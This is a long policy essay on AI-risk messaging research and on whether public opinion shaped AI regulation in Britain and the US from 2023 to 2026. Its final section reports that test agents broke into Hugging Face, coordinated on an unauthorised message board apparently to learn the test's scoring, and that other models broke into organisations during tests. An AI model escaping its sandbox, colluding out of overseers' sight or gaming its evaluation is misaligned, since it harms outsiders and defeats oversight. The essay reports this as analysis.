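Some critics of the AI safety field think that talk of extinction does damage by distracting people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or stressed its benefits.

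People worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. A campaigner can therefore mention both without reducing the audience's concern about either. The result is also evidence against the strongest version of the theory about death, which would predict that people dismiss headlines about catastrophe.

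But the experiments could not detect whether one AI issue distracts lawmakers from another. Survey respondents can worry about deepfakes and superintelligence at once, but parliamentary time is limited, and a minister with room for one AI bill may have to choose between them even if voters would like action on both.

### From intention to signature

Battiston and colleagues gave people a chance to act, although their messages were about the economy rather than extinction. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an imaginary politician, or no statement. They could then choose one of three petitions on Change.org. Almost 43 per cent of participants said they intended to sign one, but only about 3 per cent of all participants did.

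Inconvenience probably explains part of the drop. The researchers wanted to offer the petition link right after the question, but the polling company did not allow it, so people had to finish the survey and then sign on another website. Real campaigns face similar obstacles, so there is still reason to be cautious about relying on stated intentions.

The statements changed people's opinions more than their willingness to act. The pessimistic statement, the kind safety campaigners use, raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced that willingness by about 3 points. The fall in mobilisation that the paper is known for therefore came from messages that campaigners are unlikely to use. The results on signing cover only intentions, because the researchers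 could not match actual signatures to statements.

When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the groups no longer differed in the policies they wanted. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had fallen, which may have drowned out the effect. The participants had also read only one short statement, once, so the result may not apply to a campaign that repeats its message for years.

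### Talks, films and personal stories

A book or a film has much longer to make an argument. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) measured the effect of a March 2026 talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Nate Soares co-wrote. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions.

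Of roughly 180 people there, 89 answered a survey both before and after. They estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The effect was largest among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, of whom nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

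People who choose to attend an evening event about a book with that title are unusual. They already put the risk at about 50 per cent, whereas the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put it at 5 per cent in answer to a similar question. There was no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares asked their questions again the same evening, so they could not tell whether the change lasted or whether anyone acted on it.

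Stories about one person seem to work better than statistics. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, but stories with an identifiable victim did so more than statistical ones. Participants also found the stories with a victim more vivid, which the researchers think explains the difference. This is a problem for messages about extinction, because a disaster that kills everyone has no particular victim. A writer could follow one family through it, but the story would be imaginary.

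Films and videos reach far more people than a lecture does. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about superhuman AI, had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). View counts don't measure whether the trailer changed anyone's beliefs, and people who watch it may never see the film.

The best sign that an extinction message can lead to action is the surge in PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his warning. Volunteering takes more commitment than answering a survey. But sign-ups had already been rising, and Coxon's position may have mattered as much as his words. Fortune (2026) suggested that his resignation drew a different response from earlier departures partly because Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a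 decade above 10 per cent.

An experiment on AI's energy use suggests that the speaker matters little. Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, found that negative messages increased support for regulation and that it hardly mattered whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. Neither had given up a job to do so, however, so the result may not apply to someone like Coxon.

Survey results and sign-ups could also differ because a survey measures how a message affects people on average, while a movement recruits from a tiny minority. If one British adult in 10,000 volunteered for PauseAI, it would gain more than 5,000 people, yet a trial with 3,467 participants would probably include none of them. A message that has no effect on nearly everyone could still be the best way to find full-time organisers, but it would be a poor way to gather the many mildly committed voters who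 make up most of a constituency.

### Reach or exactness

Messages about concrete harms may bring in more people, but those people may want laws that do not reduce existential risk. For example, a ban on companion chatbots for children does not stop a company from training a superintelligence. People who join because they fear extinction are more likely to insist on limits on training.

The choice depends on two quantities. Suppose a message about children recruits k times as many people as one about extinction, and everyone in the second group supports a halt to superintelligence. The message about children then produces more supporters of a halt only if the share of its recruits who come to support one is greater than

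1/k

If a message about one harm recruits twice as many people as a message about another, more than half of them have to take up the second harm as well. If it recruits seven times as many, about 15 per cent is enough. The experiments give only a rough idea of this multiple, k, and none of them followed people who joined over one harm to see whether they later took up another. The calculation also counts all recruits equally, although one committed organiser may be worth a hundred signatures, and leaves out the risk that a larger group will steer the movement towards its own cause.

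*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that one law can both protect children from chatbots and help prevent a catastrophe, even if its supporters never think about extinction, because both aims may require independent testing, reports of serious incidents and a regulator with real powers. The essay's main example is the British Online Safety Act. Public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a girl who had been shown harmful material on social media, helped produce a broad law that ministers can extend and have since applied to AI chatbots. The author admits that nobody has shown that a narrow concern can lead to rules for the most powerful AI systems.

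A regulator set up to protect children will mostly inspect products that children use. It may have no authority over a system that a company keeps for its own research, which could be the most dangerous one. Safety specialists would have to get internal systems included while the law was being drafted, and parents might not care much about that clause if companies offered to support the bill without it.

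The right message also depends on the audience. ControlAI won over British parliamentarians while speaking openly about extinction, but its staff could answer objections in person and ask for a particular policy, which isn't possible with a poster. A campaign could make the exact argument to legislators and a broader one to voters, but journalists and opponents will notice if the two conflict.

### The case for candour

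Some people object to choosing messages by how well they test. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who thinks fears of extinction are badly mistaken, writes in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that he respects people who sincerely hold those fears. But he objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn it against AI. His example is a large British study, apparently Social Change Lab's, which he takes as evidence that the extinction argument has failed and that campaigners will switch to arguments about warfare and the environment.

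Ng is not neutral, since he supports federal preemption. His criticism is still awkward for campaigners, because he thinks the public already exaggerates AI's environmental harm, which scored 100 in the British trial. He argues that data centres are very efficient for the work they do. A campaigner who privately agreed with him but led with the environment because it tested well would be misleading people.

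A campaigner who worries about both AI's effects on children and human extinction can talk about children first without deceiving anybody. But she is being deceptive if she hides her main reason for campaigning because her listeners wouldn't join if they knew it. Hiding it is also risky, because recruits who discover it later may feel used, and opponents already describe public concern about AI as manufactured.

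Candour may also help a campaign keep its aim exact. Supporters who know from the start that it is about extinction have less reason to stop campaigning when a law on chatbots passes. There may be fewer of them, since a frank message will put off people who find the argument absurd. But it lets supporters judge whether a proposed compromise deals with the danger they joined to prevent.

Campaigners may be able to open with a message that is both popular and honest. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions to messages about AI. The most successful message began with present problems, including jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then moved to the Hugging Face break-in, and finally to future catastrophe. It appealed to both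 conservative and liberal men and women.

The break-in gave campaigners a middle step in this story, whereas in 2023 they had to go straight from chatbots to extinction. However, the dials only measured approval among people in a room, and turning a dial takes even less commitment than signing a petition.

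## Whether public concern changed AI policy, 2023 to 2025

A campaign can win public support without changing the law. From 2023 to 2025, most Americans told pollsters they wanted AI regulated more tightly. In the same years, Britain, the United States and two American states made seven major decisions about advanced AI, some of which matched what the public wanted. That doesn't show that public opinion caused them, because scientists, companies, governors and parents' groups were also trying to influence policy. Political scientists have spent decades trying to distinguish public influence from coincidence.

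### How opinion and policy move together

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, compared changes in American opinion with changes in American policy from 1935 to 1979. A policy change that follows a shift in opinion in the same direction is better evidence of influence than a match at a single moment, which may be an accident. They found that the changes agreed considerably, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. They also concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, though they warned against assuming that American government is responsive everywhere.

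On this evidence, 2023 was a promising year for AI campaigners, because public concern about AI jumped and then stayed high. But AI was a low priority for the public, which should have weakened the effect of that concern on policy.

Holmberg (1997), in *Dynamic Opinion Representation*, notes that Page and Shapiro did not examine whether political elites had shaped public opinion before it affected policy. AI policy raises the same problem. In the spring of 2023, famous scientists warned of extinction, newspapers reported the warnings, and pollsters found a worried public. A minister who acted that summer may have been listening to the scientists rather than the voters.

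Most political scientists agree that public opinion influences policy, and more so on salient issues. Legislators have to pay attention to an issue before they can act on it. *Who Leads?*, a study of legislators and the public on social media, cites earlier research in which Congress held more hearings on the economy, health or the environment when more Americans named that issue the country's most important problem. A government that follows the majority on an issue few people care about, while ignoring the public's main worries, is responsive only in a narrow sense.

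*Democracy's Denominator*, however, finds little or no relationship between public opinion and policy outcomes across hundreds of issues on the American national agenda between 1947 and 2000. On the most salient issues the relationship is negative, possibly because a problem stays in the news when the government fails to do what people want. The paper starts from the national agenda rather than from surveys, which cover only the questions that pollsters chose to ask. This limitation of surveys also applies to AI, since advocates and lobby groups paid for many of the polls on AI bills.

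### Whose opinion counts

The best-known challenge to the idea that governments follow the public comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens gathered survey answers on 1,779 policies proposed from 1981 to 2002, estimated support for each at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. He concluded that when the groups disagreed, policy followed the well-off and was "virtually unrelated" to what people on low and middle incomes wanted. In 2014 he and Page argued that economic elites and business groups had strong influence of their own and that ordinary citizens had almost none.

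Gilens and Page argue that ordinary Americans get their way only when elites happen to agree with them, which they call "democracy by coincidence". The wealthy and the average American want much the same things, so both often get their way. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, Bashir (2015) stresses that Gilens and Page are making a claim about causes, and doubts that the data can support it. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found that the rich and the middle class usually agree, and that the rich win only slightly more often when they disagree.

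Support for a policy among people at the 50th and 90th income percentiles is so closely correlated (r = 0.94) that the two groups' influence is hard to separate. Gilens therefore looked only at policies on which two groups differed by more than ten points. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) shows that this step alone can produce Gilens's famous result. As an invented example, suppose each row of this table contains the same number of policies.

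| Who likes the policies more | Support among low earners | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|
| High earners | 40% | 30% |
| High earners | 60% | 40% |
| Low earners | 60% | 20% |
| Low earners | 80% | 30% |

In each half of the table, a policy with 20 points more support among low earners is 10 points more likely to pass. When the halves are combined, policies with 40, 60 and 80 per cent support all pass 30 per cent of the time, because the two middle rows average 30. Low earners then seem to have no influence. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

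In the example, among policies with equal support from low earners, those that high earners like more still pass more often, and Enns finds something similar in the real data. He doubts that this proves high earners' power, because they overwhelmingly opposed some of the policies that had this advantage, though less than low earners did.

Enns then treated the public as one group and compared it with organised interests. Public support and business support both predicted whether a policy passed. The estimate for the public was somewhat larger (3.11 against 2.37 on the same scale), but chance could explain the difference. Enns recounts in *Reconsidering the Middle* that he and Gilens had already agreed, in an earlier exchange, that people on middle incomes get the policies they favour fairly often, though Gilens thought not often enough to satisfy them.

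This evidence doesn't settle how much power AI companies have. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which two Californian schoolteachers might earn together. Gilens's survey data don't separately measure the preferences of billionaires, who, along with very large companies, are the main opponents of strict AI laws.

### When business wins quietly

Research on business power comes closer to the AI case. Culpepper, in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, compares how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can put many people out of work, but the public rarely takes an interest in takeover rules, so parties and legislatures largely stay out of the matter. Culpepper (2012), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, summarizes the main finding as "business power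 goes down as political salience goes up."

Companies do well in quiet politics because officials defer to their expertise and leave hard questions to committees that the companies help to fill. Voters can interrupt this only if politicians think voters are watching, and *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) argues that politicians usually come to think so because of press coverage. The training of large AI models suits quiet politics especially well because hardly anyone outside the industry understands it.

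Business sometimes wins even when an issue gets wide publicity. Swiss business groups lost popular votes on executive pay and immigration, but they helped turn voters against an inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized firms. Businesses are weaker when they disagree among themselves. After the financial crisis, when David Cameron's government in Britain made clear that it would impose harsh reforms on large banks, each bank began to fight for its own interests and neglect their shared ones.

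### Four tests for a policy decision

These findings suggest four questions for judging whether public concern changed a decision on AI. Was the issue salient to voters at the time? Did the decision-makers cite public opinion? Who else wanted the same result? What would probably have happened if the public had not cared?

Salience, a criterion drawn from Page and Shapiro and from Culpepper, is the easiest to check. Whether a politician cites the public is weaker evidence either way, because she may invoke voters to justify something she already wanted to do, or yield to them while claiming to follow the experts. It also matters whether she cites what the public wants or what would keep the public safe, since anyone can claim to protect people without asking what they want.

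The dispute over Gilens and Page is the reason to look for rival explanations. If voters and companies both want a law, its passage is little evidence of either group's influence. A decision is more informative when they want different things. The last and most important test is whether officials would have made the same decision without public concern. This always involves some guesswork, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 if the public had been indifferent. The order of events can still help, since a decision that officials made before people became worried cannot have been a response to their worry.

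The public may block a policy it dislikes, help to pass a weakened version of one it likes, or help to pass a strong one. Blocking is easiest in the American system, because a bill has to get through committees, pass two chambers and be signed, and its opponents need to stop it at only one of those stages. In what follows, a strong AI law is one that can stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous system. A law that only requires companies to publish plans and report accidents is weaker, although it may still be useful.

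### Bletchley Park

The decision to hold the British summit of November 2023 came out of private meetings rather than public alarm, even though ChatGPT was less than a year old and AI was constantly in the news.

On 24 May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) describes a discussion of safe development and governance. TIME's *Ground zero for AI safety* reports that, after some talk about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his guests by asking about the risks. According to two people who knew what had happened, he asked why the three had signed a statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to the summit. The Center for AI Safety did not publish that statement until 30 May, so either Sunak had learned of it early or the two people had merged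 separate conversations.

Rishi Sunak announced the UK's AI summit in June 2023, when lawmakers had only begun to think about chatbots. Policymakers were "in a state of panic" at the time, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), which links their alarm to the statement on extinction risk from AI.

Sunak's own words also suggest that he was not responding to public fear. On 26 October he quoted the experts' statement about extinction and listed dangers from chemical weapons to child abuse, as the Jersey Evening Post's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics* (2023) reports. But he told the public that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now". He was more worried than he wanted his voters to be. A politician answering public fear usually starts by agreeing with it, but Sunak opened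 the speech by calling himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology (Sunak, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023).

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Rishi Sunak spoke of seizing the opportunities of AI while giving people peace of mind that the government would keep them safe. He promised to protect the public, but nothing in that promise suggests that they had demanded anything.

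Other pressures on Sunak worked against the summit. The Institute for Government (2023) wrote that critics disliked the summit's narrow guest list and "doom-laden focus", and that world leaders were slow to accept invitations. The American vice president, Kamala Harris, did not confirm her attendance until the week before. Sunak responded by giving a major speech and publishing a discussion paper on the risks. He seems to have believed the scientists, and may also have wanted Britain to lead on something after leaving the European Union.

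The 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park produced no binding rules. The countries that attended signed the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) calls a landmark agreement on the need to work together on the safety of the most advanced AI. Companies also agreed to give governments early access to their systems, but *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023) says there were few details about how this would work.

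Elites acted first in this case. Sunak would probably have held the summit even without the public's interest in ChatGPT, though it would have had less political appeal. He might well not have held it if the scientists and executives had not issued their warnings. Some of them had chosen the outside game by signing a public statement, so the case also shows that a public message can work mainly by influencing the officials who read it.

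### The American order of October 2023

On 30 October, two days before the summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies to tell the government when they trained models above a very high threshold of computing power, and to share their safety test results. It also gave agencies dozens of tasks on fraud, discrimination, jobs and national security.

Transformer counts Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, along with Britain's new AI institute, among the successes of direct work with policymakers (the "inside game"). The sequence of events supports this. Biden's officials had met the heads of the main companies in May and obtained voluntary safety promises from seven of them in July. The order's opening passage lists fraud, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to security as risks, and the passage cites no polls. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff,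 told reporters that the president had become more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI.

Public concern may have influenced what Biden's executive order on AI covered. Its sections on workers, consumers and civil rights reflect worries that unions and civil rights groups had raised for years. The reporting rule for large models addressed the concerns of a much smaller group, and few voters could have known such a rule was possible. Biden would probably still have signed an order if the public had been indifferent, though it might have been shorter.

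Donald Trump cancelled Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. Most Americans wanted more regulation of AI, yet the repeal did him almost no political harm, because hardly anyone who cared about the order could punish him for ending it. Transformer makes a similar point about the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which includes testing and disclosure rules that safety advocates had promoted from inside regulatory bodies. By late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of the act. Advocates who work through officials can get a policy adopted without voters, but the policy may have few defenders when the officials change.

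### California's SB 1047

In 2024, polls and company lobbying were on opposite sides of a California bill, SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced it in February. It was a strong bill by the standard used here, and it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

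The legislature passed it by about three votes to one in each house. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Both sides had commissioned polls on the bill. The AI Policy Institute, which wanted regulation, polled Californians three times that summer and found between 59 and 70 per cent in favour. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against.

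Most of the gap comes from how the questions were worded. The institute's question described a bill that would require safety tests and make companies liable for catastrophes if they had not taken proper precautions. The Chamber's described a new state agency that would decide how companies could develop AI, with fines of tens of millions of dollars for those that disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and mentioned warnings that businesses would leave California. The institute's question left out the main argument against the bill, but the Chamber's was worse because it left out the bill's purpose. The Chamber's description also became out of date in August, when Wiener removed the proposed agency.

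It seems that most Californians liked the idea of safety tests but few had heard of SB 1047, so Newsom could sign or veto the bill without much fear of voters. In his veto message, he promised to protect the public from real threats but did not discuss what the public wanted. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, so it applied to large models doing harmless work but might miss a small one used to run a power grid. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

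Supporters suspected that the second point mattered more. OpenAI, Google, Meta, investors and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi of San Francisco, had opposed the bill. Newsom's technical objection may have been sincere, and some researchers shared it. But if he objected only to the threshold, he could have asked for a different one during the nearly seven months the bill was before the legislature.

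SB 1047 fits poorly with a simple version of Culpepper's theory, because business won even though scientists, film stars and billionaires publicly took sides. But most of the attention came from people who already followed technology, and Culpepper's theory is about whether voters are paying attention. The industry was also divided. Elon Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic decided that its benefits probably outweighed its costs after Wiener accepted some of the company's amendments.

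Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the same month, including limits on election deepfakes and on digital copies of actors. It was clear who these limits would protect, and the actors had a union that had recently gone on strike. But the limits also placed little burden on the big laboratories, so the comparison does not prove that Newsom signed them because their supporters were organised.

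Public approval probably helped SB 1047 pass the legislature, where members could vote for it knowing it was popular. It was not enough to prevent a veto when the governor had to choose between an unorganised majority and an organised industry.

### The 99 to 1 vote

Companies then asked Congress to stop states from making such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass Trump's large budget bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The ban's passage through the House was a nearly pure case of quiet politics. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in it.

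Ted Cruz, the Republican who led the Senate effort to ban state AI laws, tied the ban to federal broadband money so that it would fit the rules for budget bills. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected to the ban, and Steve Bannon attacked it on his show. On 29 June, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed to a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and images. She abandoned the compromise the next day, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

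Leicht attributes the result to popular opposition that looked spontaneous. He argues that Bannon and Blackburn channelled it and that supporters of the ban had no good response.

Several other explanations each have some support in the record. Governors and attorneys general were defending state power, including their own, and would have done so over almost any subject. Blackburn had a large music industry to defend in Tennessee, which had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She had also spent years on a federal bill to protect children online. When she abandoned the compromise, she said the ban could let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", and she did not give extinction as a reason.

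Her change of mind gives a little evidence about the relative influence of populist pressure and interest groups. The compromise was meant to address the concerns of artists and parents, and she might have stayed with it if those concerns had been purely technical. But critics made the reasonable legal objection that the exemptions were too weak, because they would not have covered laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. So she may have yielded to public anger, to lawyers, or to both. Populist pressure and interest groups are hard to separate here because the groups were telling her supporters what to be angry about.

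The 99 to 1 vote also exaggerates the opposition to the ban. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed it, so four Republicans were enough to remove it. Blackburn and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, had both objected to it in public. Once the ban was certain to fall, the other senators had little reason to go on record supporting it, and even Cruz voted to take it out. The margin therefore doesn't show that 99 senators felt pressure from voters.

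Still, public concern looks closer to decisive here than in the other cases. The ban passed the House while few people were paying attention and failed within weeks of becoming notorious, as Culpepper would predict. The president's party controlled both chambers, and much of the AI industry wanted the ban. Without the outcry, Cruz might have kept enough Republican votes, particularly for a shorter ban. But the concern was about many things, and most of it was not about existential risk. The public also only helped block a policy. Blocking it left states free to regulate AI but did not make any of them do so.

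### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act left out

California acted first. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academic experts to suggest a better approach. In June 2025 they recommended rules based mainly on disclosure, and Wiener rewrote his proposal along those lines as SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, sponsored it in the lower house. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated large changes before signing it in December, and the legislature agreed to enact them afterwards. The table compares the main provisions of the two laws with those of the vetoed bill.

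| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE as passed in June | RAISE as agreed in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 30% of the cost of the computing power used in training | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

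The ban on dangerous releases was removed from both laws. SB 53 requires a company to explain how it deals with catastrophic risk but does not forbid it to release a model that outsiders consider too dangerous. Wiener also dropped a requirement for outside audits that would have begun in 2030. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so its largest fine, $1 million, is at most 0.2 per cent of such a developer's revenue for a year.

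Both policies were weakened but still became law. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers and makes it illegal for a company to lie about its safety plan. Before 2025, no American state had rules of this kind for the most advanced models.

Voters were paying hardly more attention than in 2024. When officials explained their decisions, they spoke of public trust and California's economy, and Newsom relied on his experts' report. There are strong explanations for the new rules besides public concern. The main companies had already promised to publish safety plans, and several had signed a European code of practice with similar duties, so the new rules added little to their burden. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Companies that feared fifty different state laws could also hope that a mild California law would become the national model, and Hochul brought New York's law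 close to California's.

Public concern probably helped the bills pass, though indirectly. Newsom had vetoed a bill that polled well and had promised to try again, which made it harder for him to refuse a gentler version. Lawmakers in both states knew that voting for AI safety was popular. And if the Senate had kept the ban on state laws, either bill might have been unenforceable. But public support for regulation was about as strong before the bills were cut down as it was afterwards, and the industry had much more say than the public over what the final versions contained.

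This is roughly what one would expect when voters agree on an aim and leave the details to others. A poll can show a governor that people want AI companies held responsible, but it gives her little reason to prefer a $30 million fine to a $3 million one, or to keep a release clause that few voters know about. Lobbyists have strong reasons to care about both.

### The order against state laws

Supporters of preempting state AI laws tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual defence bill. Republican leaders in the House gave up in early December because they lacked the votes, so Congress had refused preemption twice in six months.

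On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that pursued the same aim without Congress. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Finally, it called for a draft federal law that would override state rules.

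The order fails the test of salience, since only 7 per cent of Americans put AI among their five priorities for the government that month. Trump justified it by the need to beat China and to spare companies fifty different regulatory regimes, and did not claim that voters had asked for it. The most obvious rival explanation is the influence of investors, AI companies and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI. The administration wanted preemption regardless of public concern. But public concern and the opposition of the states had blocked it in Congress, so the administration resorted to an executive order, which is weaker because a president cannot repeal a state law by decree.

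Public feeling also affected the order's wording. Under the order, the draft law should not override state rules on child safety, one of Blackburn's objections in the summer. There is no such exemption for laws about catastrophic risk. Unlike parents, the supporters of SB 53 did not yet have a constituency that the White House was wary of provoking.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, despite the order. Whether the states could keep their laws now depended on judges and on whether Congress, in an election year, would refuse a third time to override them.

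## The 2026 incidents, the midterm elections and what followed

The first large test of whether warning shots and public anger change AI policy came in 2026. AI agents attacked a real company in July, and Americans voted for a new Congress on 3 November. The test was messy because voters were also angry about a war with Iran, rising prices and the spread of data centres.

### What changed after July

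Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which the test should have kept apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring worked. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April.

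These incidents were much closer to the safety field's predictions than Bing Chat's threats had been. The agents did things their makers had not asked for, and outsiders bore the consequences.

Navigator's question about which five issues the government should focus on gives the best before-and-after comparison. The share choosing AI rose by about half a point a month between December 2025 and August 2026, then by about five points a month until early October. The August poll was taken after the break-in, so most of the rise came at least a few weeks later. By then Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, company leaders had called for slower progress, and the election campaign was at its height. People may have taken time to react to the break-in, or these later events may have mattered more.

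Support for regulation hardly moved. About two-thirds of Americans wanted more of it both in the Annenberg centre's poll before the break-in and in Navigator's October poll after it, though the polls' questions differed. The summer's events seem to have made people care more about a view that most already held.

In an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 per cent a high risk of many jobs disappearing, and 33 per cent a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Without an earlier poll using the same question, nobody can say how much the break-in raised the first figure. But the gap between 73 and 33 per cent is what one would expect if people saw the attack mainly as a computer security problem. Many safety researchers saw it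 as a sign that people could lose control of AI.

### Data centres, jobs and prices

For many Americans, data centres were the most visible part of AI in 2026. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 per cent opposed a data centre in their own community, as did 52 per cent of Republicans, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Asked to explain their views in their own words, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or the AI industry.

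AI safety campaigners who count every opponent of data centres as an ally are therefore including many people whose stated worry is water or noise. These people may be more uneasy about AI than their stated reasons suggest, though. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that data centres symbolised both rising energy prices and the fear of losing jobs to AI.

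PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute found Americans had also become more concerned over the past year about AI's environmental effects. This concern could have grown even without any hacking by AI agents.

Voters also had many reasons besides AI to be angry. The price of petrol had risen from $2.98 to $4.30 a gallon in about eight months, according to NPR's *A new poll shows what voters are thinking 2 weeks out* (2026). Trump's approval had fallen to 39 per cent. AP-NORC found that 68 per cent of registered voters wanted the next Congress to make ending the war with Iran one of its highest priorities, according to Outlook India's *Trump Agenda Trails Cost Of Living And Iran War In Voters’ Priorities*.

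### What governments did before the vote

By mid-September members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI, but McDaniel (2026) warned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that they might take a long time to do so. Two weeks later, News From The States (2026) judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

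The boldest proposal was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in both houses in September. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until the government has an agency to protect the public from AI risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of pending bills. In one poll that month, most voters said they supported the bill.

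The pause in the bill is weaker than it sounds because Congress could end it by setting up the agency, even if no one had learned to make advanced AI safe. The bill also defines superintelligence unusually broadly, with criteria that include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had arguably already met the second criterion. The ban might not apply to any system yet if a system has to meet every criterion, but it could apply to products already being sold if one is enough.

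A milder bill had more bipartisan support. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). They introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The bill would require developers of the largest models to report incidents and accept independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

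That last power makes the FRONTIER Act a strong law by the standard used for SB 1047, and it extends to systems that companies keep to themselves. But the bill's sponsors had published their framework before the break-in, so the break-in cannot be why they started work on it.

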